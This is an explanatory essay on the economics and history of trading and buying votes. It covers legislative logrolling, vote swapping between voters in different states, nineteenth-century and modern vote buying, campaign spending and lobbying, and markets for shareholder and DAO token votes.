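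Earmarks returned in 2021 with new disclosure rules. For the 2022 fiscal year, Congress funded almost 5,000 projects for about 9 billion dollars, less than 1% of the spending it approves each year. That is a small sum if it keeps the government open. But earmarks did not bring back bipartisan voting in the House. More than a hundred House Republicans requested projects for the following year, and only nine voted for the final spending bill in December 2022. A member who expects the bill to pass anyway can vote against it and still get the project. Earmarks probably help leaders most when they need a few more votes and can take a project away from anyone who refuses.

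### Swapping votes across states

Ordinary voters can trade votes with people who live elsewhere, though not across hundreds of bills as legislators can. In almost every American state, the presidential candidate with the most votes wins all of the state's electoral votes. In 2000, a vote for the Democrat Al Gore could matter a great deal in Florida but was useless in Texas, which George W. Bush was certain to win. Ralph Nader of the Green Party had no chance in either state. His supporters hoped he would get 5% of the national vote, which would have given the party public funding for the next election, and a vote in Texas counted as much toward that goal as one in Florida.

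Several websites therefore matched Nader supporters in close states with Gore supporters in safe ones. A Nader supporter in Florida, for example, would promise to vote for Gore, and a Gore supporter in Texas would promise to vote for Nader. The swap would leave both candidates' national totals unchanged but give Gore one more vote in a close state. As with logrolling, the deal hurts people outside it, in this case Bush's supporters.

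The usual estimate is that about 15,000 people took part in vote swapping in the 2000 presidential election, including around 1,400 Nader supporters in Florida. These numbers were tiny compared with Nader's 2.9 million votes, but Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by only 537 votes, so another 538 swaps there would have made Gore president.

Some of the sites closed before election day. On 30 October 2000, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened to prosecute the owners of voteswap2000.com under laws against vote buying. They shut the site down, as did the owners of a similar one, and later sued. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that the threat had violated the First Amendment. The court held that people who agree to swap are expressing political views and cooperating to advance them, with no money changing hands. It accepted that California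 had an interest in preventing fraud and corruption, but found that shutting down the sites restricted far more speech than this required. The ruling is binding only in the western states that the court covers. (Whether swapping is morally different from selling is a separate question.)

British voters can do the same across constituencies, since each constituency elects one member of parliament. In 2001, the singer Billy Bragg set up a vote-swapping website for Dorset. Labour supporters in West Dorset promised to vote Liberal Democrat, and Liberal Democrats in South Dorset promised to vote Labour. Labour took South Dorset from the Conservatives by 153 votes, but the Conservatives held West Dorset, so only one side of the deal won a seat. Labour might have won South Dorset without the swaps, since it had lost there by only 77 votes in 1997.

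A later site, Swap My Vote, has matched voters at general elections since 2015, including the one in July 2024. Even 10,000 pairs would average only about 30 voters in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. That is rarely enough to change a result, although Labour won Hendon by 15 votes in 2024. A site has no way to count how many of the people it paired kept their promises.

### Moral trade and trust

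The philosopher Toby Ord gave a general account of such exchanges in *Moral Trade* (2015). In a moral trade, people with different moral views each do something for the other's cause, and both think the world is better as a result. For example, someone who cares most about poverty could give up meat if a person who cares most about animals gives money to the poor. A vote swap works the same way when the voters care about the country rather than their own gain. The swap can make things better by both voters' standards but worse by the standards of everyone who wanted Bush to win.

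According to Ord, people making these deals have to trust that their partner will vote as promised, and also that the partner wouldn't have voted that way anyway. A secret ballot makes it hard to check whether the partner kept the promise. A photograph of a completed ballot is weak proof where voters can ask for a replacement, and some places ban such photographs. It is hard under any system to check how the partner would have voted without the deal. Many Nader supporters in Florida might have lost their nerve and voted for Gore without a swap, in which case their partners in Texas gave Nader a vote and got nothing in return.

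Both voters can trust a stranger because neither loses much if the other cheats. The Gore supporter in Texas gives up a vote that could not have helped Gore win the state. If the Nader supporter in Florida is cheated, Nader loses one vote towards his 5% target, which he missed by a wide margin, finishing with 2.7%.

Other deals between voters are much easier to abuse. Two neighbours who support opposing candidates could agree to stay at home, which would save them both a trip without changing the result. But either could gain by secretly voting, and someone who never planned to vote could make the deal and remove an opponent's vote without giving up their own. Members of Congress have long made a similar arrangement, called a pair, in which a member who is present agrees not to vote because an opponent is absent. They can rely on it because their votes are public and they will need each other's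 cooperation again.

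## Records of bought votes, campaign spending and lobbying

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans voted largely in public, which made their votes easy to buy. Parties printed their own ballots, known as tickets, often in a distinctive colour or size, and anyone could watch voters hand them in.

A newspaper account from the period, headed *Buying Voters*, describes a man who had announced that his vote would cost 25 dollars. A canvasser marched him to the poll window and gave him a ticket, which he passed to the election judge without looking at it. Bystanders were disgusted, and some proposed hiring an auctioneer to sell the voters who were still holding out.

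Parties also bought votes in bulk. In 1888, a letter attributed to William Dudley, treasurer of the Republican National Committee, told party workers in Indiana to divide the "floaters", who sold their votes to whoever paid, into blocks of five. A trusted man with the necessary money would take charge of each block and make sure all five voted as agreed.

Turnout in this period was very high, and the political scientist Walter Dean Burnham saw the decades from the 1840s to the 1890s as a golden age of participation. *BeforeSecret Buying*, an essay from the University of Virginia, points out that this view assumes the votes were genuine; a man paid 25 dollars to vote may not have cared who won.

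### A vote market in Ohio

Ohio introduced the secret ballot in 1891, but people in Adams County, a rural area on the Ohio River, were still selling their votes in 1910. A vote sold for anything from a drink of whiskey to 25 dollars, according to the historian Genevieve Gist, quoted in Teaching Cleveland's *Ohio county was poster child of voter fraud* (2017). The average price was 8 dollars, well over 200 dollars in today's money.

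Albion Blair, a local judge who admitted to having once taken part himself, called a special grand jury that December. Hundreds of people came to confess, some after walking all night. Most got suspended sentences, but five men from the town of Manchester got eight months in the workhouse, as *Several Are Sent to Jail in Adams County, Ohio* reported at the time. Sellers also lost the right to vote for five years, according to another newspaper report, *Graft and Corruption*. Blair (1917), in *What Corrupt Practices in Elections Did to Adams County, Ohio*, gave the final count as 1,691 of the county's 6,505 electors, or 26%.

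The true share was probably higher. Gist puts the amount spent on votes in the November 1910 election at about 20,000 dollars, enough to buy 2,500 votes at the average price, or 38% of the electorate. While the grand jury was still sitting, Blair and the special prosecutor estimated that they had indicted only a third of the guilty. The New York Evening Post's *Selling Votes* concluded that nearly half of the county's men of voting age had sold their votes.

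The parties seem to have gained little from buying votes. Their leaders sometimes agreed to stop, but gave in when voters demanded their usual payment. Parties also struggled to find candidates, because anyone who ran had to contribute a year's salary to the fund for buying votes. In the model by Dekel and colleagues, the weaker party never bids, but in Adams County both parties seem to have kept paying, and the money went to the voters.

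### How buyers adapted to the secret ballot

Under the secret ballot, the government prints a single ballot with every candidate on it, and voters mark it in private. Most American states adopted this system between 1888 and 1896. The economist Jac Heckelman (1995) estimated that it lowered turnout in elections for governor by about 7 percentage points. He argued that turnout fell because parties stopped paying for votes they could no longer check. Illiteracy may explain part of the fall, since a man who couldn't read could hand in a party ticket but might struggle with a printed list of names.

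Even when buyers can't see how people vote, they can see who turns up, so paying someone to vote or stay home is a much easier deal to enforce than paying them to vote a particular way.

| What the buyer pays for | Change in the margin | What the buyer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent switches sides | 2 votes | How the person voted |
| An opponent stays at home | 1 vote | Whether the person voted |
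| A supporter who would have stayed at home votes | 1 vote | Whether the person voted |

In *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser found evidence of such a change in newspaper reports from rural New York between 1879 and 1908. Before the state introduced the secret ballot in 1890, most reports were about parties paying people to vote. Afterwards, reports of parties paying opponents to stay home became much more common. Newspapers were often openly partisan and had reason to exaggerate the other side's corruption, but that was true both before and after the reform.

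Paying supporters to turn out has a similar advantage. The political scientist Susan Stokes had argued that Argentina's Peronist party gave gifts to people who were mildly opposed to it, and used its local networks to work out how they had voted. *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?* (Simeon Nichter, 2008) reanalysed her survey and found that the gifts went mainly to strong supporters. Such gifts would be wasted if the party wanted to change people's minds, but they make sense if some supporters would otherwise have stayed at home. The survey can't rule out that years of gifts had turned people into supporters.

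Buyers can also choose people who will feel obliged to return a favour. Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter (2012), in *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, interviewed politicians' brokers in rural Paraguay and had villagers play a game with real money that measured how readily each person repaid generosity. A villager who scored one standard deviation higher was about 44% more likely to receive an offer for their vote. Brokers can identify such people because they know their neighbours well.

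A gift can win votes even if the candidate can't know who will feel obliged. In Kenya, candidates hand out cash at rallies to crowds they can't monitor. Eric Kramon (2017) argues in *Money for Votes* that the cash shows voters that a candidate is serious, has resources and will look after poor people. A candidate who gives nothing may look weak, so all of them have to pay.

Some buyers still get around ballot secrecy. The first seller can smuggle a blank ballot out of the polling station. The buyer marks it and gives it to the next seller, who casts it and brings out another blank one, and they repeat this all day. Photographing the ballot with a phone is simpler but less reliable. Courts still hear cases in countries where vote buying is now rare. *BeforeSecret Buying* mentions two people from Magoffin County, Kentucky, whom a federal jury convicted in 2016.

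### How common vote buying is now

Researchers usually use surveys to estimate how many people are offered something for their votes, but respondents may not want to admit to something illegal or shameful. A list experiment lets them report it without admitting it directly. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see a short list of things that campaigns do, such as visiting people at home, and say how many happened to them but not which. The other half see the same list with vote buying added. If the first group reports an average of 1.5 items and the second 1.7, about 20% of people experienced vote buying.

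Ezequiel Gonzalez-Ocantos and colleagues (2012) used a list experiment after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections. When interviewers asked people directly, only 2.4% said they had received a gift or favour in exchange for their vote. The list experiment's estimate was 24.3%. Daniel Corstange (2012) used the same method in Lebanon and estimated that more than half of voters had sold their votes in the 2009 election.

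The method is less precise than a direct question because the other items on the list add noise. If the number of items people report has a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 members, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so an estimate of 24% could mean anything from 12% to 36%. The gap between the two methods also varies from place to place. Chad Kiewiet de Jonge (2015) ran list experiments in several Latin American countries and found that people in some of them hid very little. People may feel no shame about accepting gifts where almost everyone does.

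In some countries, many people report being offered something for their vote even when asked directly. In surveys by Nigeria's statistics bureau and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, about a fifth of adults said that someone had personally offered them money or a favour for their vote. These surveys don't show how many people accepted the offer or changed their vote.

In October 2024, Moldova held a referendum on writing the goal of joining the European Union into its constitution. The police said that a network led by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, had sent about 39 million dollars to more than 130,000 people in the two months around the vote. That averages about 300 dollars each, in a country where many pensioners live on less than that a month. The amendment passed by only about 10,500 votes. If the money switched one in ten recipients from yes to no, the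 amendment would have won by a much larger margin without it.

The police answer to a government that Shor wanted to defeat, so there is reason for some caution about their figures, although courts have convicted some of the people involved. In August 2025 a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, governor of the Gagauzia region, to seven years in prison for channelling illegal money to Shor's party. The governing pro-European party kept its majority in the election the following month. As in Uganda, many people who accepted money may have voted for whomever they liked.

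### Elon Musk's payments to voters

In October 2024 America PAC, a political committee founded by Elon Musk, launched a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Only registered voters in seven closely contested states could sign. Musk announced that every day until the election, a signer chosen at random would receive 1 million dollars, and the committee later said it had paid 18 people. Two signers from Arizona sued, and *Musk, America PAC Settle $1M Petition Giveaway Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports that Musk and the committee settled the case.

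The signers who sued Musk and America PAC alleged fraud, not vote buying. Musk's own lawyer had told a court in Philadelphia that the winners were "not chosen by chance" and were paid spokespeople. InternetUA's *Суд не повірив у випадковість* (2026) reports that the committee had assessed candidates on things like their family situation, criminal record and social media activity. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that a jury could hear one signer's fraud claim. Musk and America PAC settled both cases in October on undisclosed terms, without any finding that they had broken the law.

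The payments in Wisconsin came closer to buying votes. Before the state's Supreme Court election in 2025, America PAC offered voters 100 dollars for signing a petition against "activist judges" and another 100 dollars for each voter they referred. Musk also gave two people cheques for 1 million dollars at a rally. According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk escapes bribery suit* (2026), he had advertised the cheques as thanks for taking the time to vote. The plaintiffs argued that Wisconsin law forbids offering anyone more than 1 dollar to vote.

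The state's election commission thought Musk had probably broken the bribery law and voted 5 to 1 to refer the matter to prosecutors (Votebeat, *Elon Musk won’t face criminal charges for offering voters $1 million checks*, 2026). The special prosecutor declined to bring charges because he thought no jury would convict (Bauer, *Elon Musk's Wisconsin election bribery case, charges won't be filed*, 2026). On 18 November 2026 a judge dismissed a civil suit by two voters and a campaign group, ruling that they had no right to sue because "undermining democracy" was not a concrete enough injury. None of these decisions settles whether the payments were legal.

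The 100-dollar offers resemble the turnout buying that Nichter describes. People who sign a petition against activist judges probably already prefer the conservative candidate, and signing gives the campaign their contact details. But signers didn't have to vote to get paid. Musk and his committee spent more than 20 million dollars, and their side lost by about 10 percentage points.

### The cost of the 2026 midterms

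Candidates and political groups spent close to 12 billion dollars on the federal elections of November 2026, a record for a midterm, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets in Dominican Republic Post's *How US midterms have cost a record $12bn* (2026). That is about 50 dollars per eligible voter, or 100 dollars per person who voted. OpenSecrets' total for 2022, given in Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026), was 16.7 billion dollars, but that included state elections, and the federal part was about 8.9 billion.

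The tracking firm AdImpact put advertising alone at more than 12 billion dollars for the 2026 midterms, in a separate count that also covers state and local contests. Greenwood (2026) reports in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* that these were the first midterms to exceed a presidential election cycle in advertising spending.

House and Senate candidates spent about 3.2 billion dollars, according to USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). Outside groups, which can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate, spent 3.69 billion dollars on these races, 68% of it to attack candidates rather than support them, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

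A few people provided much of this money. The 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave at least 1.03 billion dollars, most of it to the Republican side. Musk gave Republicans 445 million dollars, about as much as 4.4 million people giving 100 dollars each. Democratic candidates made up for some of this by outspending Republican candidates, 2.2 billion dollars to 1.4 billion.

Much of the outside money came from megadonors and from groups linked to artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency and support for Israel, according to KLCC's *This year's midterms are the most expensive in U.S. history* (2026). The main cryptocurrency fund, Fairshake, started 2026 with more than 190 million dollars. Leading the Future, a fund backed by investors and executives in artificial intelligence, raised 125 million dollars in 2025.

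Fairshake became famous in 2024, when 53 of the 58 candidates it supported won. That record is weak evidence of its power, because many of them were already likely to win, and a fund seeking allies in Congress has good reason to back likely winners. Its most important race was probably in Ohio, where it spent about 40 million dollars against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, who lost by less than 4 percentage points. Even if the money made no difference to the result, other politicians could see that opposing the industry might lead to heavy spending against them.

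In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed one of the remaining limits on campaign spending, ruling 6 to 3 that political parties can spend as much as they like in coordination with their candidates (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026). The Court had upheld these limits in 2001. Individuals' gifts to parties are still capped (Winger, *U.S. Supreme Court Expands the Ability of Political Parties to Spend*, 2026), but the caps on gifts to parties are much higher than those on gifts to candidates. In 2026 a donor could give a candidate 3,500 dollars per election and a national party committee 44,300 dollars a year, and the party can now spend that money on advertisements planned with the candidate.

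### Whether spending wins elections

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) tried to isolate the effect of spending by studying pairs of House candidates who ran against each other more than once. The candidates' personal qualities stay much the same between contests, so comparing the contests should give a better estimate of that effect. He found that an extra $100,000, at 1990 prices, raised a candidate's share of the vote by at most about a third of a percentage point.

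This fits the small effects of advertising in field experiments. In the 2026 campaign, Republicans and their allies spent more than 100 million dollars trying to help Senator John Cornyn of Texas win his primary, but he lost. Money may matter more in elections that get less attention. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision ended bans on independent political spending by companies and unions in about half of the states. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016) compared those states with the rest and found that the decision raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points.

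Spending limits also affect who runs. Brazil introduced limits for mayoral elections in 2016. Each town's limit depended on how much its candidates had spent four years earlier, with a minimum limit for the towns with the cheapest campaigns. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and colleagues used this formula in *Money and Politics* (2022) to compare similar towns with stricter and looser limits. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to win again. Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) likewise found that in British elections since 1885, fewer people ran and incumbents did better when Parliament allowed candidates to spend more.

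In Brazil, the stricter limits did not noticeably improve schools or health services in the short run. More open elections are still worth having if we care about equal political influence, but they don't guarantee different policies.

### Access and the returns to lobbying

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that if money could buy laws, companies should want to spend far more of it. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent about 3 billion dollars on the 2000 federal elections, while the federal government was spending almost 2 trillion dollars a year. A firm that could secure a billion-dollar subsidy for a few thousand dollars in donations would have a strong reason to give more.

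Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed about 40 studies of how donations affect legislators' votes. In roughly three quarters, donations had no significant effect or appeared to push votes against what donors wanted. They concluded that most people give because they enjoy taking part, the same reason they join a club or support a charity. This explanation was reasonable for 2000, when most of the money came from individuals giving modest amounts, but it fits 2026 less well because 25 people provided more than a quarter of what outside groups spent.

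A low price also doesn't prove that little is for sale, as Dal Bó's example of the developer shows. Threats can be as cheap as bribes. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that an interest group can influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent. If the politician gives in, the group never spends the money, so there is no record of it. Fairshake's large reserves could work this way.

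Interest groups also spend money on lobbying. Companies and other organisations spent about 4.4 billion dollars on federal lobbying in 2024, and unlike campaign spending, this continues in years without an election. Donations and lobbying often go together because a donation helps to get a meeting, where a lobbyist then argues for a particular law. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donations do help to get meetings.

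Lobbyists' revenue gives a good idea of what access to politicians is worth. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%. The lobbyist knew as much about the law and the industry as before, so clients must have been paying for access to the senator. This doesn't show that the senator did what the clients wanted.

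Some estimates of the return on lobbying are very high. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of about 5% instead of 35%. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) calculated that firms which had lobbied for the law saved 220 dollars in tax for every dollar they spent. But any company with profits abroad could use the lower rate, even if it had spent nothing on lobbying. The calculation also covers only a successful campaign, and Congress ignores most of what lobbyists ask for, so the figure doesn't show what lobbying usually returns.

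Karam Kang (2016) included unsuccessful lobbying in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. She estimated how much lobbying changed the chance that Congress would adopt each of many energy policies. The effect was very small, but the average return was still more than 130% because the policies were worth so much. For example, if a policy is worth 500 million dollars to an industry, and 1 million dollars of lobbying raises its chances by half a percentage point, the expected gain is 2.5 million dollars.

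Kang's result helps explain why donations and lobbying rarely show up in studies of individual votes. An effect of half a percentage point is far too small to detect in a roll call. The result doesn't fully explain why firms spend so little, since an investment that returns 130% should attract more money. One reason may be that firms in the same industry all benefit from a law, so each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying.

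### Whose preferences become law

Researchers also look for unequal influence by comparing what people at different income levels want with what the government does. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy between 1981 and 2002. They estimated each proposal's support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and noted which large interest groups supported or opposed it. Then they checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years.

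In separate analyses of each group, policy seemed to follow the wishes of both middle-income and affluent people. In a model that included both of them and interest groups, the influence of middle-income people almost disappeared. A proposal had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance was about the same at any level of support among middle-income people.

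Affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things, which weakens the claim, made in news reports about this finding, that the United States was an oligarchy. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

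The agreement also makes the original model unreliable. The model has to estimate each group's influence from the mostly small differences between their opinions, and surveys measure opinions with some error. If the survey measured affluent people's views slightly more accurately, the model could attribute to them influence that both groups share. Omar Bashir (2015) tested this kind of model and concluded that it could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

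Gilens (2015) replied that people who get what they want only when richer people want it too have "democracy by coincidence", which can end as soon as the two groups' interests differ. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he had separately examined proposals on which support among middle-income and affluent people differed by at least 10 percentage points. Policy on these proposals followed the preferences of the affluent but not those of the middle-income group. This is a better test than counting majorities, because 51% support in one group and 49% in the other is hardly a disagreement. But it uses fewer proposals, so the results are less certain.

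The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Affluent people probably have more influence than others, but ordinary people still get most of what they want, and even the affluent often fail to get new laws passed. The study also doesn't show that money causes the difference in influence, since richer people also vote more, write to their representatives more often and have more in common with them.

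The *Citizens United* decision provides a more direct test of how campaign money affects laws. Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, followed the states that had to drop their bans on corporate spending. These states then adopted more business-friendly policies than similar states that had never had a ban. The difference appeared only on issues that affect companies broadly, which makes a general shift to the right a less likely explanation.

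Recent European studies suggest that removing money from campaigns would solve only part of the problem. Parties in northern Europe get much of their income from public funds, and Norway bans political advertising on television. Yet *Not Just Money* (Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, 2021) found that decisions by the German parliament between 1980 and 2013 followed the views of better-off citizens much more closely than those of the poor. Wouter Schakel (2021) found a similar bias in the Netherlands, and Ruben Mathisen (2023) found one in Norway. The size of the bias is open to dispute in Europe too. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, 2024), which compares many countries, suggests that it is small.

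## Legal markets for the votes of shareholders and token holders

Most countries ban the sale of votes in public elections, but company shareholders can often sell theirs legally, and so can members of some blockchain organisations. These votes come with property. Someone with 1,000 shares usually has 1,000 votes, so the rich have more votes than the poor before anyone trades. Owners also have a common interest in the value of what they own, and those who dislike how a company is run can sell their shares and leave. Citizens have one vote each, disagree about what a government should do, and can't easily leave the country when they lose an election. (Leaving doesn't fully protect owners either, because if everyone expects a bad decision, the price falls before they can sell.)

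*The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) gives the usual reasons for tying votes to shares. Owners have an incentive to vote well, and an outsider who thinks the company is badly run can take control by buying shares. But investors have found ways to get the votes without the ownership.

### Borrowing shares to vote

Shareholders can vote at a company meeting if they own their shares on a set day, called the record date. In the United States in the late 1990s, the meeting typically took place 54 days later. An investor could borrow shares for the record date, return them the next day and still vote at the meeting. The lender would still bear any change in the share price and get back any dividend, but would lose the vote.

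Most people who borrow shares do so to sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. To isolate the loans made for votes, Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007), in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, compared lending on record dates with lending on the ten trading days before and after. They used records of about 250,000 loans by a large American bank from November 1998 to October 1999, covering 6,764 record dates.

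The bank had lent out an average of 0.22% of a company's shares on an ordinary day and 0.275% on a record date, so some borrowers clearly wanted votes. But they paid almost nothing extra for them. Borrowing a million dollars' worth of shares normally cost about 8 dollars a day, and on the record date it cost about 20 cents more.

Borrowed votes can still matter in a particular contest. Before one annual meeting, managers of the property company British Land revealed that a rebel investor, Laxey Partners, had borrowed 90% of the shares it was about to vote.

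Christoffersen and colleagues think votes are so cheap because shareholders mostly want the same thing, a more valuable company, but some know better than others how to vote for it. Those who don't know lend their votes to people who do. If shareholders knew how to vote but wanted different outcomes, lenders would charge for their votes.

Several of their results fit this explanation:

- Borrowing for votes was more common in companies where some traders seemed to know much more than others, judging by the gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold the shares.
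- It was also more common in companies that had done badly. The increase on the record date averaged 0.15% of shares in companies that had performed worse than their industry, compared with 0.09% in the others.
- In Britain, investors borrowed fewer votes when a research service had warned that a proposal on executive pay broke good-practice guidelines. The warning probably helped shareholders decide how to vote for themselves.

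A price near zero is weaker evidence than these patterns. Even a small shareholder who knows how to vote would accept very little for a vote that is unlikely to change the result. About 90% of stocks were also so easy to borrow that a little more demand would not have raised the price. Some lenders may not have been paying attention. In a survey of large investors, 70% said they rarely or never asked for lent shares back just to vote.

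Shareholder proposals got more support, and management proposals met more opposition, at companies where more shares were borrowed for their votes. Christoffersen and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the borrowers were not helping bad managers keep their jobs. But the researchers could not see how the borrowers voted, and the same discontent could have caused both the borrowing and the opposition.

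Shareholders' votes have a price when enough people want them. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) found that share prices fall and trading surges just after the record date, which determines who can vote at the next meeting, especially before controversial votes. In 91% of cases, companies announce this date only after it has passed, so most investors can't plan around it, but the New York Stock Exchange sells the dates in advance to selected investors. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Oracles of the vote* describes research in which challengers to a company's board were more likely to win seats when the value that a vote adds to a share was high around the record date.

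### Voters with no stake in the company

Someone who borrows shares for a day can vote on the company's future without caring whether it does well. In *Empty Voting and Hidden Morphable Ownership*, Hu and Black call this empty voting, which means having more voting power than economic interest in the company. The most worrying case is a voter who gains when the share price falls.

Suppose company A is about to overpay by 1 billion dollars for company B. A fund that owns 5% of B would gain 50 million dollars from the deal. If the fund also borrows shares in A, it can vote those shares for the deal without bearing any of A's loss.

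Something similar nearly happened in 2004, when Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals at a high price. The hedge fund Perry Corp., which owned shares in King, bought 9.9% of Mylan and used contracts to protect itself against a fall in Mylan's share price. Mylan abandoned the deal before its shareholders could vote.

Christoffersen and colleagues could both be right along with Hu and Black, because the former's evidence is about the average vote and the latter worry about exceptions. A shareholder who lends a vote without knowing how to use it also cannot know whether the borrower wants the company to succeed. Henry Hu and Lawrence Hamermesh argue on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024) that changes among large investors are separating votes from ownership faster than people realise.

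### Delaware's rule on vote buying

Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, whose courts stopped treating vote buying as automatically illegal in 1982. In 2002 some Hewlett-Packard shareholders accused the company of buying a large investor's votes to get its merger with Compaq approved. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Buy Shareholder Votes* (2024), the judge wrote that shareholders may do "whatever they want with their votes", including selling them to the highest bidder. But managers can't use the company's money to buy votes on a bitterly contested deal that would transform the company, unless they can show that this doesn't harm shareholders' voting rights.

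In *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), a director named Kurz had bought 150,000 shares to secure enough votes in a fight for control of a company. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Delaware Court of Chancery Redefines Record Holders*, the lower court thought vote buying could include separating votes from economic interests, even when no company money was involved. On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court held that Kurz had done nothing improper in buying the votes, although the seller had signed an agreement prohibiting the sale. Its reasons, according to Potter Anderson's *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* (2010), were that there was no evidence of fraud and that Kurz had bought the economic interest in the shares along with the votes.

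Shareholders of Delaware companies can sell their votes, but a court might still stop a buyer who would profit from damaging the company.

### Shareholder Vote Exchange and Mercury Vote

In 2021 Preston Yadegar founded Shareholder Vote Exchange, a website where shareholders could auction their votes for a single meeting while keeping their shares. Buyers had to declare that they would gain if the company's share price rose. In January 2024 a vote cost about one cent, and the site had sold about 200,000 votes, according to Optimizer Online's *Sell Your Proxy Votes?*.

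Individual investors have many unused votes they could sell. They vote only about 30% of their shares, compared with more than 80% for institutions such as pension funds, according to figures from Broadridge, a financial technology company, cited in Hulse (2025). Optimizer Online suggests the true figure for individuals is closer to 10%.

The site's best opportunity came in the spring of 2024, when the investor Nelson Peltz and others tried to win seats on Disney's board. An anonymous buyer offered $100,000 for 500,000 votes, or 20 cents each (Lehane, *Disney Proxy Fight Gets Ugly*). Shareholders had offered only a little over 20,000 votes for sale, and the full order would have been only about 0.03% of Disney's votes. The board's candidates won by a "substantial margin" (Confino 2024, *Disney shareholders just handed Nelson Peltz a stinging defeat*).

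By then the exchange was closing. Levine (2024), in *Shareholder Vote Exchange*, points out that Disney should have been the best possible case for the exchange, since the contest was expensive and close and Disney had many small shareholders. Yadegar told Levine that there was an opportunity but his company was not in a strong position to take it. The exchange had sold fewer than a million votes in total.

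One problem was that small shareholders had little to gain. Someone with 100 Disney shares would have earned 20 dollars from the anonymous buyer, or 1 dollar at one cent a vote, which is hardly worth registering for.

Buyers also couldn't be sure of getting what they paid for. A shareholder can sell a vote and then cast a new one, which cancels the first. If a broker has lent the shares to someone else, both the owner and the borrower may receive voting papers. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that buyers pay a small sum in advance for the right to buy a vote later, to avoid paying for cancelled votes.

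Professional investors could also get votes more cheaply by borrowing shares. At the rates Christoffersen and colleagues found, borrowing 55 million dollars' worth of Disney shares for a day, enough for 500,000 votes, would cost about 450 dollars. The borrower would need 56 million dollars as security and would have to act by the record date, often before knowing what was on the ballot. An exchange could sell votes after that date, but few buyers seem to have thought the extra time was worth 100,000 dollars.

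Buying votes still looks cheap compared with campaigning. CLS Blue Sky Blog estimates that a vote in a contested board election is worth 0.2% to 0.6% of the share price, so 5% of the votes in a company worth 1 billion dollars might cost 200,000 dollars. Optimizer Online's *Mercury Vote Also Begs to Differ* reports that in the 17 board contests that reached a vote by September 2025, challengers spent an average of 3.2 million dollars and companies 5.3 million. The estimate assumes that enough shareholders would sell their votes, but too few did at Disney.

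Mercury Vote, founded in 2024, is trying again with a similar auction. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The platform for buying and selling proxy voting rights* (2024) quotes the company's plan to collect unused votes and sell them to activist investors. In late 2025 the company's website still had little beyond a short description and photographs of its managers, according to Optimizer Online.

### How LobbyFi sells votes

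A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that runs a blockchain project by voting with tokens, usually with one vote per token. Anyone can buy the tokens, much as anyone can buy shares. Many DAOs let holders hand their votes to a delegate while keeping the tokens, as Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*. One of the largest DAOs governs Arbitrum, a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper. Its token is ARB.

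LobbyFi has built a market on this system. Token owners who don't want to vote delegate their votes to LobbyFi, which sells them as a single block for each proposal and pays the owners from the proceeds. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, by Colebrander and Nave, describes two ways to buy the block.

The simpler way to buy LobbyFi's block of votes is to pay a fixed price in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The other way is a winner-takes-all auction, in which buyers put money into a separate pool for each option on the ballot. Suppose the minimum is 0.5 ETH, two people each put 0.3 ETH into the pool for candidate A, and one person puts 0.5 ETH into the pool for candidate B. The whole block then votes for A, whose pool has 0.6 ETH, and B's supporter can take the money back. If no pool reaches the minimum, LobbyFi abstains. Bidders also risk losing the block to someone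 who pays the fixed price.

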